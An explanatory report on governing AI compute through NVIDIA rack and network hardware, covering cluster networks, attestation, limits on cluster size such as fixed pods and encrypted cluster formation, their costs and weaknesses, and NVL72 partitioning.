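# Governing AI at cluster level through Nvidia's rack systems and networking

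## How an AI cluster is connected and what could be governed there

An AI cluster is a large group of processors that share a network and work together on one computation. The processors are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, need clusters because training on one chip would take far too long. In a technical article on its Rubin generation of hardware, NVIDIA projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 trillion tokens of data within a month would take about 64,000 GPUs of the older Blackwell generation, or 16,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, a single Rubin GPU would need more than 1,300 years, even if it could hold the model.

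Hardware appeals to people who want to govern AI because a chip is in one place at a time and few companies make chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Most proposals therefore put the control inside the chip, for example as a licence check or a location report, but the equipment that joins the chips is another candidate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that training a state-of-the-art system requires high-bandwidth communication between chips, which makes those connections a natural place to check or limit what a developer is doing. A control point is a component where someone could observe, verify or enforce a rule about a cluster. Tracing how data moves through the cluster helps show where the control points might be.

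### One training step

Training repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. Suppose a developer has divided a cluster into groups of GPUs, called replicas, that each hold a complete copy of the model. At the start of a step, every replica takes a different batch of training data. Its GPUs pass the batch through the model layer by layer, constantly swapping intermediate results because each GPU stores only part of the model. The replica then compares the model's predictions with the real data and works backwards to calculate the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. This list of changes is called the gradient.

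Each replica now has a different gradient because each saw different data. Before changing any parameters, the replicas average their gradients, an operation known as all-reduce, and each applies the same average. This keeps the copies identical, and the next step can begin. Without the exchange, the developer would have many separate models, each trained on a small part of the data.

This pattern also appears in power use. A chart in NVIDIA's Rubin article shows that during large-scale training, GPU power across the cluster is high while the chips compute and falls sharply while they communicate.

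In inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, an operator may run a hundred replicas of the same model. The GPUs within each replica still exchange data constantly, but very little passes between replicas, because each serves its own users and doesn't need the others' answers.

Rough arithmetic shows the size of the gap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya updated in April 2026, estimates the traffic between users and a 256-GPU unit that serves a large language model. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token travels in a wrapper of roughly 250 bytes, for a total of 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A training replica of the same size, working on a model with one trillion parameters, would have a gradient of two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that gradient once would take nearly six hours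 over a 0.77 Gb/s link, or about a sixth of a second if each of the 256 GPUs had its own 400 Gb/s connection.

The comparison is crude because Cankaya's figure covers user traffic but not the loading of models from storage, and the gradient figure assumes that replicas exchange everything, uncompressed, at every step. Researchers have developed low-communication training methods to avoid exchanging that much data. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain the idea of limiting the data rate between groups of chips. A limit could leave inference nearly unaffected while making conventional training impractically slow.

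### The networks inside a data centre

NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, part of its guide for cloud companies, describes four separate networks. They differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and a rule that makes sense on one may be useless on another.

The fastest network in an AI cluster is the scale-up network, which lets the chips in a server or rack work almost as one processor. NVIDIA's version is NVLink. The GPUs that can reach one another over it form an NVLink domain, which spans 72 GPUs in the company's current NVL72 racks. Data within the domain runs over copper, which can carry signals at these speeds only a few metres. Lockwood explains in his notes on supercomputer design that the GPUs must therefore sit very close together, so power and cooling limit how large a domain can grow. Every switch added to the rack also uses power that a GPU could have used.

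The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. A GPU's data leaves through a network card and travels, mostly over optical fibre, to a switch, a box that forwards data between its many ports. In a typical layout, the cards plug into "leaf" switches and the leaves plug into a layer of "spine" switches, so any GPU can reach any other in a few hops. NVIDIA sells two technologies for this network, InfiniBand and a type of Ethernet called Spectrum-X. The reference design in its guide extends to 64 blocks of up to 1,152 GPUs, or 73,728 in all. StorageReview's *The Network Is the Accelerator* describes a further tier, "scale-across", in which NVIDIA's Spectrum-XGS equipment links whole data centres.

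According to NVIDIA's article on NVLink, the scale-up domain carries most of the traffic that cannot tolerate delay, such as intermediate results exchanged within a replica, while scale-out networks are critical for large training jobs that spread data over many replicas. Besides forwarding data, NVLink switches perform part of the all-reduce by adding up numbers as they pass through, which NVIDIA says can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half.

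A third network, which NVIDIA calls the tenant access network, connects the servers to storage and the outside world. Servers usually connect to it through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and firmware that can apply rules the host server cannot change.

NVIDIA quotes NVLink speeds in bytes per second, adding both directions together, but quotes network card speeds in bits per second in one direction, so the published figures can't be compared directly. Rubin's NVLink bandwidth, quoted as 3.6 terabytes per second, is nine times its scale-out bandwidth, quoted as 1.6 terabits per second, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of only about two. The table converts all speeds to gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU in each direction. GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell-generation racks; Vera Rubin is their successor, which NVIDIA lists as in full production.

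| Network | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up (NVLink) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Scale-out (InfiniBand or Ethernet) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Tenant access (storage, users) | 25 | 12.5 | up to 25 |

The tenant access row shows the capacity of each tray's DPUs divided among its four GPUs. The Vera Rubin value is based on a preliminary NVIDIA specification of 18 dual-port DPUs per rack. On GB200, a GPU can send data to another GPU in its rack 18 times as fast as to a GPU in a different rack, compared with nine times as fast on the two later systems.

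The last network is the out-of-band management network, which gives administrators a separate way into the equipment. In the Blackwell racks, it has a single 1 Gb/s port for each four-GPU tray, which is too slow for exchanging gradients at a useful speed. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which documents a cluster design for Rubin servers, describes it as physically and logically isolated from the networks that carry the workload. It reaches the management ports of the servers, switches, storage and power distribution units, so it is the obvious route by which an outsider might query the equipment without interfering with the workload.

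How easily an outsider can monitor a link also depends on whether it is copper or fibre. A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link without interrupting it. On some optical links, the tap can be a simple splitter that diverts a fraction of the light. Cankaya explains that a tap on a copper link has to capture the electrical signal and reconstruct it, which requires a modified switch or an extra device in the cable path. Traffic on the copper links inside a rack, where the chips work together most closely, is therefore the hardest for an independent party to monitor.

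### Observing, verifying and enforcing

If a government required permission to use more than 10,000 GPUs in one training run, the equipment could help enforce that rule in several ways. Discussions of hardware governance often fail to distinguish them.

The networking hardware could help someone observe the cluster by collecting facts about it. Much of this happens already. NVLink 6 switches stream detailed data on the state of each link, which operators use to find faults. But the data go to the operator, and a regulator who received a copy would have no particular reason to trust it.

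Verifying means checking a specific claim made by someone who might lie. Cankaya calls the party running the data centre the prover and the party checking its claims the verifier. In his scheme, the prover declares what the cluster is doing. Network taps record each passing message's time, addressing information and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. The prover keeps the messages themselves. The verifier can later pick a hash and demand the original message, and a secure facility checks that the message matches both the hash and the declaration. The verifier doesn't need to see confidential data, and the prover cannot easily invent a harmless history afterwards.

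Enforcing a rule means blocking what it forbids. For example, a network card might block data exchange with any chip not on an approved list. NVIDIA's network cards and DPUs already separate customers' traffic and limit how fast each customer can send data, but they do this for the data centre's operator. A regulator would need them to enforce rules that the operator opposes.

Hardware must meet much higher standards for enforcement than for observation, because a faulty enforcement mechanism can halt a legitimate training run, whereas a failed passive tap leaves a gap in the record. Maintenance is a further complication because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme must let operators replace them.

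### Roots of trust, signed firmware and attestation

Anyone who relies on a switch or network card as a control point has to know that its owner has not reprogrammed it. An operator with physical access might try to replace the device's firmware, the low-level software stored on it, with a version that ignores rules or reports false numbers, though manufacturers have a standard defence against this.

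The manufacturer adds a digital signature to each firmware version it releases, using a private key that it keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. At start-up, the device checks the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid, a procedure called secure boot. The root of trust is the hardware that protects the device's secret keys and on which these checks depend.

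Secure boot protects the device but gives outsiders no information about it. Attestation provides that information through a signed statement, issued by the device, about its identity and the firmware it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the IETF, the body that develops internet protocols, describes a process in which an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

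NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows how this works on the tray that holds the NVLink switches in a GB200 rack. The verifier sends a random number. A root-of-trust chip on the tray hashes the firmware, then signs the hash and the random number with a private key that only the chip can access. Including the random number stops an operator who has tampered with the firmware from reusing an earlier signed result. A small management computer on the tray collects the signed results and returns them through a dedicated management port. The verifier then checks that the key's certificate traces back to NVIDIA and compares the hash with the value for genuine firmware.

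NVIDIA also supplies those correct values. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the networking products that support the procedure, including the NVLink 6 switch chip and the last three generations of ConnectX network cards. For the ConnectX-8 card, the signed measurements include the version number of NVIDIA's firmware and hashes of both the firmware and its configuration, so they could reveal changed settings as well as changed firmware.

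Much of this machinery already ships, which makes it attractive for governance. If NVIDIA wrote a limit on connections into a card's firmware, attestation could let an outsider confirm that the card was running that version. This depends on the signing key staying secret, because someone who extracted it from the hardware could sign any statement. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against well-resourced physical attackers, including states, as an open research problem. A verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which certifies the keys and defines what counts as genuine.

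Attestation covers only what a device is and what it runs, not the size of the cluster it belongs to. A switch with genuine firmware can be part of a cluster of 72 GPUs or one of 70,000.

### What one component can know

The same blind spot is the main reason to look beyond the chip. A GPU could carry a secure meter that counts its operations and signs the total, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. The count would show how much work that GPU did, but not how many others shared the job. A developer could train a model on 50,000 GPUs and hand over reports from only 5,000 of them. Every report would be authentic, but the total would be too low by a factor of ten. Collecting reports from all 50,000 would correct the total, but wouldn't show whether the GPUs did one enormous run or 500 small ones. The network holds evidence of which chips exchanged data with each other, which would distinguish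 the two cases.

O'Gara and colleagues observe that network cards and switches, too, receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's main processor may have information about its own ports but none about the wider layout. For example, NVIDIA's design for clusters of eight-GPU Rubin servers has a 9,216-GPU version with 128 leaf switches and 72 spine switches. Each leaf switch connects directly to the network cards of just 72 GPUs, one in each of 72 servers. The data passing through do carry the addresses of more distant machines, but the operator's own systems assign those addresses, and Cankaya considers the physical location of a wire stronger evidence than anything written in a message's header.

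Attestation is also piecemeal. Intel's *GPU attestation* documentation describes a service that covers up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request. NVIDIA's Rubin systems extend attestation to a full rack of 72 GPUs, along with its processors and network cards. That is a real advance, but a frontier training run may occupy hundreds of racks, and a set of valid attestations does not prove that every rack in the run has been included.

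Management software, which configures and monitors a cluster and schedules its work, comes closest to showing the whole cluster, but it runs on machines the operator controls. O'Gara and colleagues think it may be the easiest option when the operator cooperates, but doubt that anyone could mandate it for enforcement without leaving easy ways around it.

Without a trustworthy view of the whole cluster, a rule about its size is hard to enforce. One approach is to gather evidence from many components and find an independent check that none is missing. Another is to write the rule so that each device can apply it using only local information. For example, chips could be sold in fixed sets that cannot form fast connections with any chip outside the set.

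## Limiting how many chips can be joined together

Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed the fixed set in January 2024. Two later designs have the same aim but are more flexible. One limits each chip's connections to a number that a regulator can raise or lower. The other encrypts the traffic between chips and controls which chips can decrypt it.

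### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues sought a way to relax US export controls without defeating their purpose. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a rule about individual chips is blunt, because the same chip can be used to answer customer queries or, alongside thousands of others, to train a frontier model. The RAND paper's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes the goal as exempting items that the controls would otherwise cover. Under their proposal, a manufacturer would sell chips in groups called pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to anything outside. The buyer could run models on a pod but would struggle to combine many pods into a training cluster.

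*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces a similar, earlier proposal to a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The proposal would have kept communication outside an authorised pod below 1 GB/s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later recommended more generally that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions (CNAS, 2024). rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes fixed sets among the mechanisms that could limit a chip's usefulness for prohibited purposes.

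This bargain offers manufacturers less than it did in 2024. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), in January 2026 the Bureau formalised a decision to permit exports of NVIDIA's H200 chips and comparable products to China. A manufacturer has little reason to build restricted pods for chips it can already sell without them, so the bargain now matters mainly for more powerful hardware.

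O'Gara and colleagues describe how a fixed set would work. Before the sale, someone assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only with the others in it. A hardware root of trust protects this authorisation. The chips also test for forbidden changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they detect any. Each chip needs to recognise only the members of its own pod, so the rule works even if nobody knows the size of the operator's whole cluster.

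The limit could also sit outside the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits built into the hardware from limits on the building around it. A regulator could require a data centre to use low-capacity cables between pods or keep the pods physically apart, then check compliance with cameras and cable inspections. This needs no new chips, but inspectors must be able to enter the building. It therefore suits a domestic regulator, or countries that have agreed to inspections, much better than the original export-control problem, where the buyer's country may not let inspectors in.

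### The adjustable cap

Pods with a fixed set of chips can't be resized after they are sold, even if a buyer earns more trust or a regulator discovers that smaller clusters are dangerous. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe an alternative in which the chips share a common design and the limit is a setting.

Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity, based on the same kind of key pair that attestation uses. Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's identity (mutual authentication). Each chip also stores a cap on how many others it may communicate with. Only a trusted entity, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap. The chips check the cap periodically, and if it has been lowered, they restrict or shut down the excess connections.

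The cap has to limit the total number of chips connected to one another, whether directly or through other chips. Limiting only each chip's direct connections would make large clusters less convenient but wouldn't cap their size. In one common form of all-reduce, the chips form a ring, and each receives data from the neighbour on one side and sends data to the neighbour on the other. A ring of 10,000 chips can average its gradients this way even though no chip communicates with more than two others. A fixed set avoids this problem because every member has the same list of permitted partners. In an adjustable scheme, someone has to count all the chips connected directly or indirectly, and no individual chip has the information to do that.

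O'Gara and colleagues also mention a cap on the total number of connected chips, which would be the right quantity to limit, but they don't specify which component would count them. They also ask whether a limit can be made remotely adjustable without making it easy for moderately resourced attackers to bypass. An attacker could try to raise the cap by sending forged instructions through the regulator's channel, a risk that a fixed set doesn't have.

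### Encrypted cluster formation

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) offers a way to do the counting. Its wider proposal, flexHEG, adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip and protects both from tampering with a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable computer that checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. In the version most relevant to clusters, an "interlock" on the chip's data path lets the guarantee processor see everything that enters or leaves the chip and encrypt what leaves.

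Encryption turns a question about cables into a question about keys. An operator can connect any two chips with a cable, but the connection is useless for training if the receiving chip can't decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne's protocol has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph of the planned cluster, showing which devices will send data to which others. Every device has a unique ID.
2. The guarantee processor on each device reads the graph and lists the devices to which it needs to send data.
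3. It sends this list to an external governance system and asks for permission. If the system approves, it returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved recipients. The request can also cover limits on bandwidth or time.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends the result to that recipient.
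6. Each recipient uses its private key to recover the session key. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipient loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the job can begin.

Public-key encryption is too slow for gradients, so the protocol uses it only to set up the connections. The protocol encrypts training traffic with the session keys using AES-GCM, a much faster method that also lets the recipient detect any change to a message.

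Suppose an operator owns 2,000 chips but has permission to use only 1,000 in one job. If the operator declares a graph that joins all 2,000, the governance system can count them and refuse. The operator could instead declare two separate jobs of 1,000, receive keys for each, and run a cable between them. But the chips in the first job have no approved recipients in the second, so their guarantee processors don't pass on the session keys. Gradients sent over the cable arrive as meaningless bits, and the two halves can't average them. Connecting the chips in a ring doesn't get around the limit, because the governance system has the whole declared graph.

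Public keys aren't secret, so the operator might find a missing one elsewhere. The limit holds only if the guarantee processor ignores any key that comes without valid approval, and if all of the chip's fast connections pass through that processor. The design therefore needs a secure enclosure as well as good cryptography. The design also can't seal a cluster completely, because a model has to send answers to users and a training job has to save its results. The connections that carry this data to machines outside the approved group still need a limit on their data rate.

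Petrie and Aarne also describe a decentralised version, in which each guarantee processor finds public keys in a local table instead of asking an outside body. This still protects the traffic from eavesdroppers, but nobody has to approve the cluster. The decentralised version limits membership only if the table is short. A table with just the members of one pod would effectively recreate the fixed set.

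### Who approves the cluster

In the approval version, whoever runs the governance system decides who can build a large cluster. O'Gara and colleagues envisage a regulator controlling the adjustable cap. This is simple enough within one country, but a government may not want a foreign regulator to have that power over its data centres. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist such leverage, and notes an earlier proposal by Petrie and others to require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments.

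Petrie and Aarne build some of this flexibility into the guarantee processor, which accepts a change to its rules only if enough of the designated parties have authorised it. Different changes can need different approvals. Replacing a broken chip might need one signature, while doubling the maximum cluster size might need several governments to agree. Whoever maintains the list of genuine devices' public keys could add false ones, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own list for outsiders to compare.

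The approval version would also give the governance system a record of every declared cluster before work starts. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency would be useful for international coordination. The record would be commercially sensitive, because the shape of a cluster reveals something about how a company trains its models, but the system wouldn't need access to the model or its data.

### Switches that do arithmetic

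An ordinary switch can forward data it can't decrypt, because it needs only the address, which isn't encrypted. But NVIDIA switches that use a feature called SHARP add up gradients in transit, so they have to work on the numbers themselves. They can't usefully add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM, because the sum of the encrypted values has no relation to the sum of the originals.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that these switches must be nodes in the scheme, with their own flexHEG protections. Each switch would decrypt the incoming data, do the addition, encrypt the result and send it on. The alternative is to turn the feature off and accept more traffic.

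Letting switches join would make a limit on cluster size only as strong as the protection on the switches. A GPU's own guarantee processor controls who can read its gradient when the GPU sends it straight to other GPUs, but if the gradient goes to a switch, that control passes to the switch, which holds readable data from many GPUs and determines where the result goes. The governance system would also have to count both the switch and the GPUs behind it.

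A related weakness comes from how the protocol shares keys. AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients, so Petrie and Aarne give each sender one session key instead of a separate key for each recipient. A group of 72 devices that all communicate with one another then needs 72 session keys instead of 5,112, and a device can encrypt a message once for all 71 recipients. But every recipient holds a copy of the sender's key, so someone who compromised one device could use the keys on it to read those senders' other transmissions or forge messages from them. To partly address forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys, which no recipient has, to sign a summary of what they have sent.

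### What the encryption costs

Encrypting everything that passes between chips might take a lot of computation, because they exchange so much data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate the amount for the H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. The cipher applies about 14 rounds of four operations to each byte, which they approximate as 50 operations. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about 25 more, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

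The H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 GB/s, counting both directions. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting and decrypting all of that traffic would take about 68 trillion operations a second. That is about 3% of the 1,980 trillion simple operations a second the chip can perform on 8-bit integers.

| Traffic on an H100 | Data rate | Operations per second | Share of 8-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
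| PCIe (to the server and wider network) | 128 GB/s | 9.6 trillion | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 68 trillion | 3% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 225 trillion | 11% |

The PCIe line in Petrie and Aarne's paper contains a misprint. It repeats the memory figure of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. The stated answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s, the PCIe speed they use elsewhere.

These percentages indicate how much computation encryption would take. An engineer would use a dedicated encryption block for it rather than the H100's 8-bit circuits, which are built to multiply matrices. Such a block can also prepare much of its work before the data arrive, which keeps delays short. The amount of computation still grows with bandwidth. At the 3.6 terabytes per second that NVIDIA quotes for Rubin, the same calculation gives 270 trillion operations a second, four times the H100's figure.

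Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. If 3% of computing capacity translated into 3% of cost, encrypting NVLink would be too expensive for most companies to do voluntarily but affordable under a mandate. A rule that treated each rack as one unit could be cheaper, because only traffic leaving the rack would need encryption. That is close to the PCIe case, and many network cards already contain encryption hardware.

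Companies also have their own reason to want encrypted links, since a customer who rents GPUs may worry that someone will copy a valuable model as it moves between chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can already encrypt PCIe traffic for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it. They add that extending this protection to several GPUs would probably require similar hardware for NVLink. If so, much of a governance scheme's cost would go toward a feature that NVIDIA has commercial reasons to build anyway. Both papers suggest random authentication checks as a less demanding but weaker substitute when a chip cannot encrypt everything.

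### A few compromised devices

A limit on connections may be easier to defeat than a limit on each chip's total computation, which an operator could exceed only by tampering with a large share of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could split a training run between supposedly separate clusters and connect them through a small number of compromised devices. Each cluster would average its own gradients first, so only the averages would need to pass between clusters.

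A bridge might need only a handful of modified chips, which would undermine a standard argument about hardware security. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, because even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't plausibly modify thousands of chips one by one. It would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspections rely on detecting violations rather than making them impossible. This is persuasive when cheating requires thousands of modified chips, but less so for a bridge.

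Inspectors would struggle to find that handful. Suppose they examine a random 100 chips in a data centre with 10,000. They are almost certain to pick at least one tampered chip if the operator has tampered with 2,000, but their chance is only about 10% if the operator has tampered with ten. Petrie and Aarne's standard for a tamper-evident enclosure is that nobody could tamper with *a large number* of devices undetected, so it doesn't cover the handful needed for the bridge.

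Defenders of cluster limits can reply that a low-bandwidth link between clusters is slow. A single device with a 400 Gb/s connection would need 40 seconds to send the two-terabyte gradient of a trillion-parameter model, while 256 such devices could send it in a fraction of a second. An operator who wanted to train in the conventional way would therefore need many compromised devices, which would be easier to detect. Low-communication training weakens this reply, since it lets the clusters exchange data less often.

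Every bridge needs a physical path between two clusters, so inspectors could also focus on the cables and devices at the boundary, which would be more productive than sampling chips at random. An enclosure can be made to respond to tampering as well as record it, for example by permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that circumventing the best enclosures is very difficult but that states can probably do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters less for a bridge because the operator has to pay it for only a few devices.

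### Repairs and different layouts

O'Gara and colleagues expect replacing failed parts to be a particular problem for fixed sets. Suppose each GPU in a pod of 72 has a 2% chance of failing permanently each year. The chance that all 72 are still working after one year is 23%, and after four years the owner should expect to have lost five or six. If nobody can add a chip to the pod, it shrinks with every failure.

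One solution is to include spare chips from the start, as manufacturers of solid-state drives do with memory. Petrie and Aarne point out that how well this works depends on the layout. In an NVL72 rack, every GPU connects through central switches, so the others can carry on without a failed one. Google's AI chips (TPUs) connect to their neighbours in a grid, so data must be routed around a failed chip. Spares also have to stay unused until something fails, or the owner has a larger pod.

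The other solution is to permit replacements, but an operator could then add chips by reporting that a working chip has failed and keeping both it and the substitute. The encrypted design handles this fairly well. When the governance system approves the new chip's ID, it can stop approving the old chip's ID, which makes the old chip useless for any later job that needs keys, even if it still works. A fixed set of chips has no such system, so the pod would need a new list of members, signed by someone with authority, and every chip would have to reject the old list from then on. O'Gara and colleagues leave secure replacement as an open research question.

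A single standard is also difficult because clusters differ. Operators buy equipment from several suppliers and connect it in different patterns, and the largest cloud companies have their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could replace their systems with flexHEG versions, but at a significant cost.

Encrypting data at the edge of each chip avoids some of this trouble. The equipment between two chips then only has to carry the encrypted data, so its make and arrangement don't matter, except for switches that do arithmetic. The interlock can also treat the chip as a black box, which makes the interlock easier to adapt to new designs. Every type of chip still needs an identity that the others can recognise and a guarantee processor that all parties trust. These are much easier to agree on within one manufacturer's products than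 between competitors.

### How close the designs are to working

The published assessments appear to disagree about the fixed set. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate both its tamper resistance and its ease of implementation as medium, and cite an estimate that it needs less than a year of research. In April 2026, Ansari rated networking limits built into chips "speculative", the lowest of his four ratings, meant for concepts with no clear path to implementation.

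Much of the disagreement disappears once external limits are separated from controls inside the chip. Ansari rates external limits on cluster size as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise think that restrictions on cables and buildings could come quickly, whereas controls inside the chip would probably take several years to develop and require the manufacturer's cooperation. Neither Ansari nor Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a limit that could be introduced quickly and would also work against an uncooperative owner.

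Al Ramiah and colleagues also doubt that cluster limits will remain useful, mainly because training methods increasingly need less communication. They add that an operator could split a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit. A cap on cluster size restricts how fast someone can train, but not their total computation. For example, 1,000 chips working for ten months can do as much as 10,000 chips working for one month. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using fixed sets only alongside a mechanism that tracks or limits total computation.

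Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the hardware into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. The total is about 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts. If NVIDIA had begun in October 2026, the older chips would remain useful for frontier training until some time between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they favour modifying or replacing the network card. Data centres could add a new card to existing servers, and a third party might be able to develop it without waiting for the next generation of GPUs. However, a control in the network card would cover only the traffic that leaves through the card, not what the GPUs exchange over NVLink.

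## NVLink switches and the NVL72 rack

A control that covers NVLink traffic has to operate in the GPUs or in the NVLink switches between them. In NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, the switches are in the same rack as the GPUs.

### Inside the rack

In its partition guide for GB200 racks, NVIDIA (2025) describes an NVL72 as 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in one chassis. Each compute tray has two CPUs and four GPUs, so the rack has 72 GPUs. The compute trays also hold the cards for the scale-out network, so data bound for other racks leaves without passing through an NVLink switch. Vera Rubin racks keep this layout.

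The switch trays in a Vera Rubin rack contain 36 NVLink switch chips. Each GPU connects to all the switch chips rather than directly to other GPUs over NVLink, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. Because every switch chip connects to every GPU in its NVLink domain and carries a slice of each one's traffic, counting the domain's members is easy. A leaf switch in the scale-out network, by contrast, connects to only a small part of a cluster.

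The trays plug into a copper backplane called the NVLink spine. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin version has 5,000 cables. On GB200, the cables come in cartridges, and a small memory chip on the cartridge stores the chassis's serial number.

Each switch tray also has an ordinary processor, which can run two programs according to NVIDIA's manual for the GB200-generation switches. NMX-Controller sets the routes between GPUs and divides the GPUs into groups. NMX-Telemetry collects data on the state of the equipment. The controller runs on one of the nine switch trays. An administrator can send it commands over the network or, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Management Software (NMX + NetQ)*, type them on the switch itself.

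### Dividing the rack into partitions

A cloud company may want to rent half a rack to one customer and half to another. The controller can put each customer's GPUs in a separate partition, a group that the hardware isolates from the rest of the rack. The controller gives the GPUs addresses and routes that reach only the other members of their partition. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, partitions don't share links, and no partition can extend beyond its NVLink domain.

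The administrator can define a partition by location or by identity. A partition defined by location includes whichever GPUs occupy certain slots. A partition defined by identity lists specific GPUs by the 64-bit number assigned to each at the factory and keeps them if they move to another slot.

By default, all the GPUs in a rack start in one partition. If the administrator changes one setting from 1 to 0, no GPU can exchange data over NVLink until someone creates a partition. According to the partition guide, the controller also checks the layout of domains that span more than one chassis. If it finds an extra chassis, two chassis with the same serial number, or a cable in the wrong port, it reports an error and won't create or change partitions until someone fixes the problem.

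An NVL72 rack can therefore already do much of what a fixed set requires, for up to 72 GPUs. It can start with communication switched off, accept only listed chips and detect some kinds of added hardware. But the operator controls all of these features. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* assigns controller setup to the operator and lets tenants manage their own partitions. An operator could therefore break a governance rule by editing the settings.

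The management software also reports faults. If a GPU or one of its links fails, the controller marks that GPU as having no NVLink connection, and the administrator can restart the job on the other GPUs. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes a monitoring interface for each rack, which other programs can query.

### What the switch trays can prove

Attestation gives a regulator some grounds for trusting what a switch tray reports. NVIDIA lists several components of a GB200 switch tray that have their own roots of trust, including the management controller, a programmable chip (FPGA), the processor's boot firmware and the NVLink switch firmware. Each can produce a signed hash of its software. The tray's processor also has a security chip that records hashes during startup. NVIDIA installs a signing key in this chip before shipping the tray, under a certificate system with a separate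 authority for each manufacturing facility.

These measurements mostly describe how the tray started. In version 4.0 of its attestation guide, NVIDIA says the security chip's measurements cover the core boot firmware, drivers and security settings. They don't include the list of partitions, which an administrator can change at any time. A tray could therefore pass attestation while the rack's GPUs are split into small partitions, and an administrator could join all 72 a minute later without changing any firmware.

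To verify a limit on partitions, an outsider would need a signed copy of the current partition list and evidence that a genuine controller produced it. The controller can already report each GPU's factory number, location and partition. NVIDIA would need to add a signature to that report and extend attestation to the controller program.

### Confidential computing and the switches

NVIDIA already sells confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and models secret even from the company that owns and operates the machines. The customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operator's software can't read, and attestation lets the customer check that the protection is on. Like the customer, a regulator needs assurance about equipment that someone else controls.

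The NVLink switches are inside the trusted boundary in some generations but not others. On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects all eight GPUs and their four switches together. Attestation covers the configuration of both. To improve performance, the mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so the switches handle readable data and the customer has to trust them. According to NVIDIA's release notes, only Hopper supports this mode.

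Blackwell GPUs add what NVIDIA calls inline protection over NVLink, but it is less clear whether a Blackwell rack is protected as a whole. NVIDIA's Rubin article describes Vera Rubin as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and its comparison table lists confidential computing as not applicable to Grace, the CPU in GB200 and GB300 racks. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server manufacturer Supermicro, advertises confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72. Given NVIDIA's article, this probably refers to protection for the GPUs rather than for the rack as one unit.

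On Vera Rubin, the protected environment spans the rack's CPUs, GPUs and interconnects. The system encrypts data between CPUs and GPUs, between GPUs over NVLink, and on the connections to other devices. Customers can check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against values NVIDIA supplies. The NVLink switches aren't on that list, even though the NVLink 6 switch chip supports attestation.

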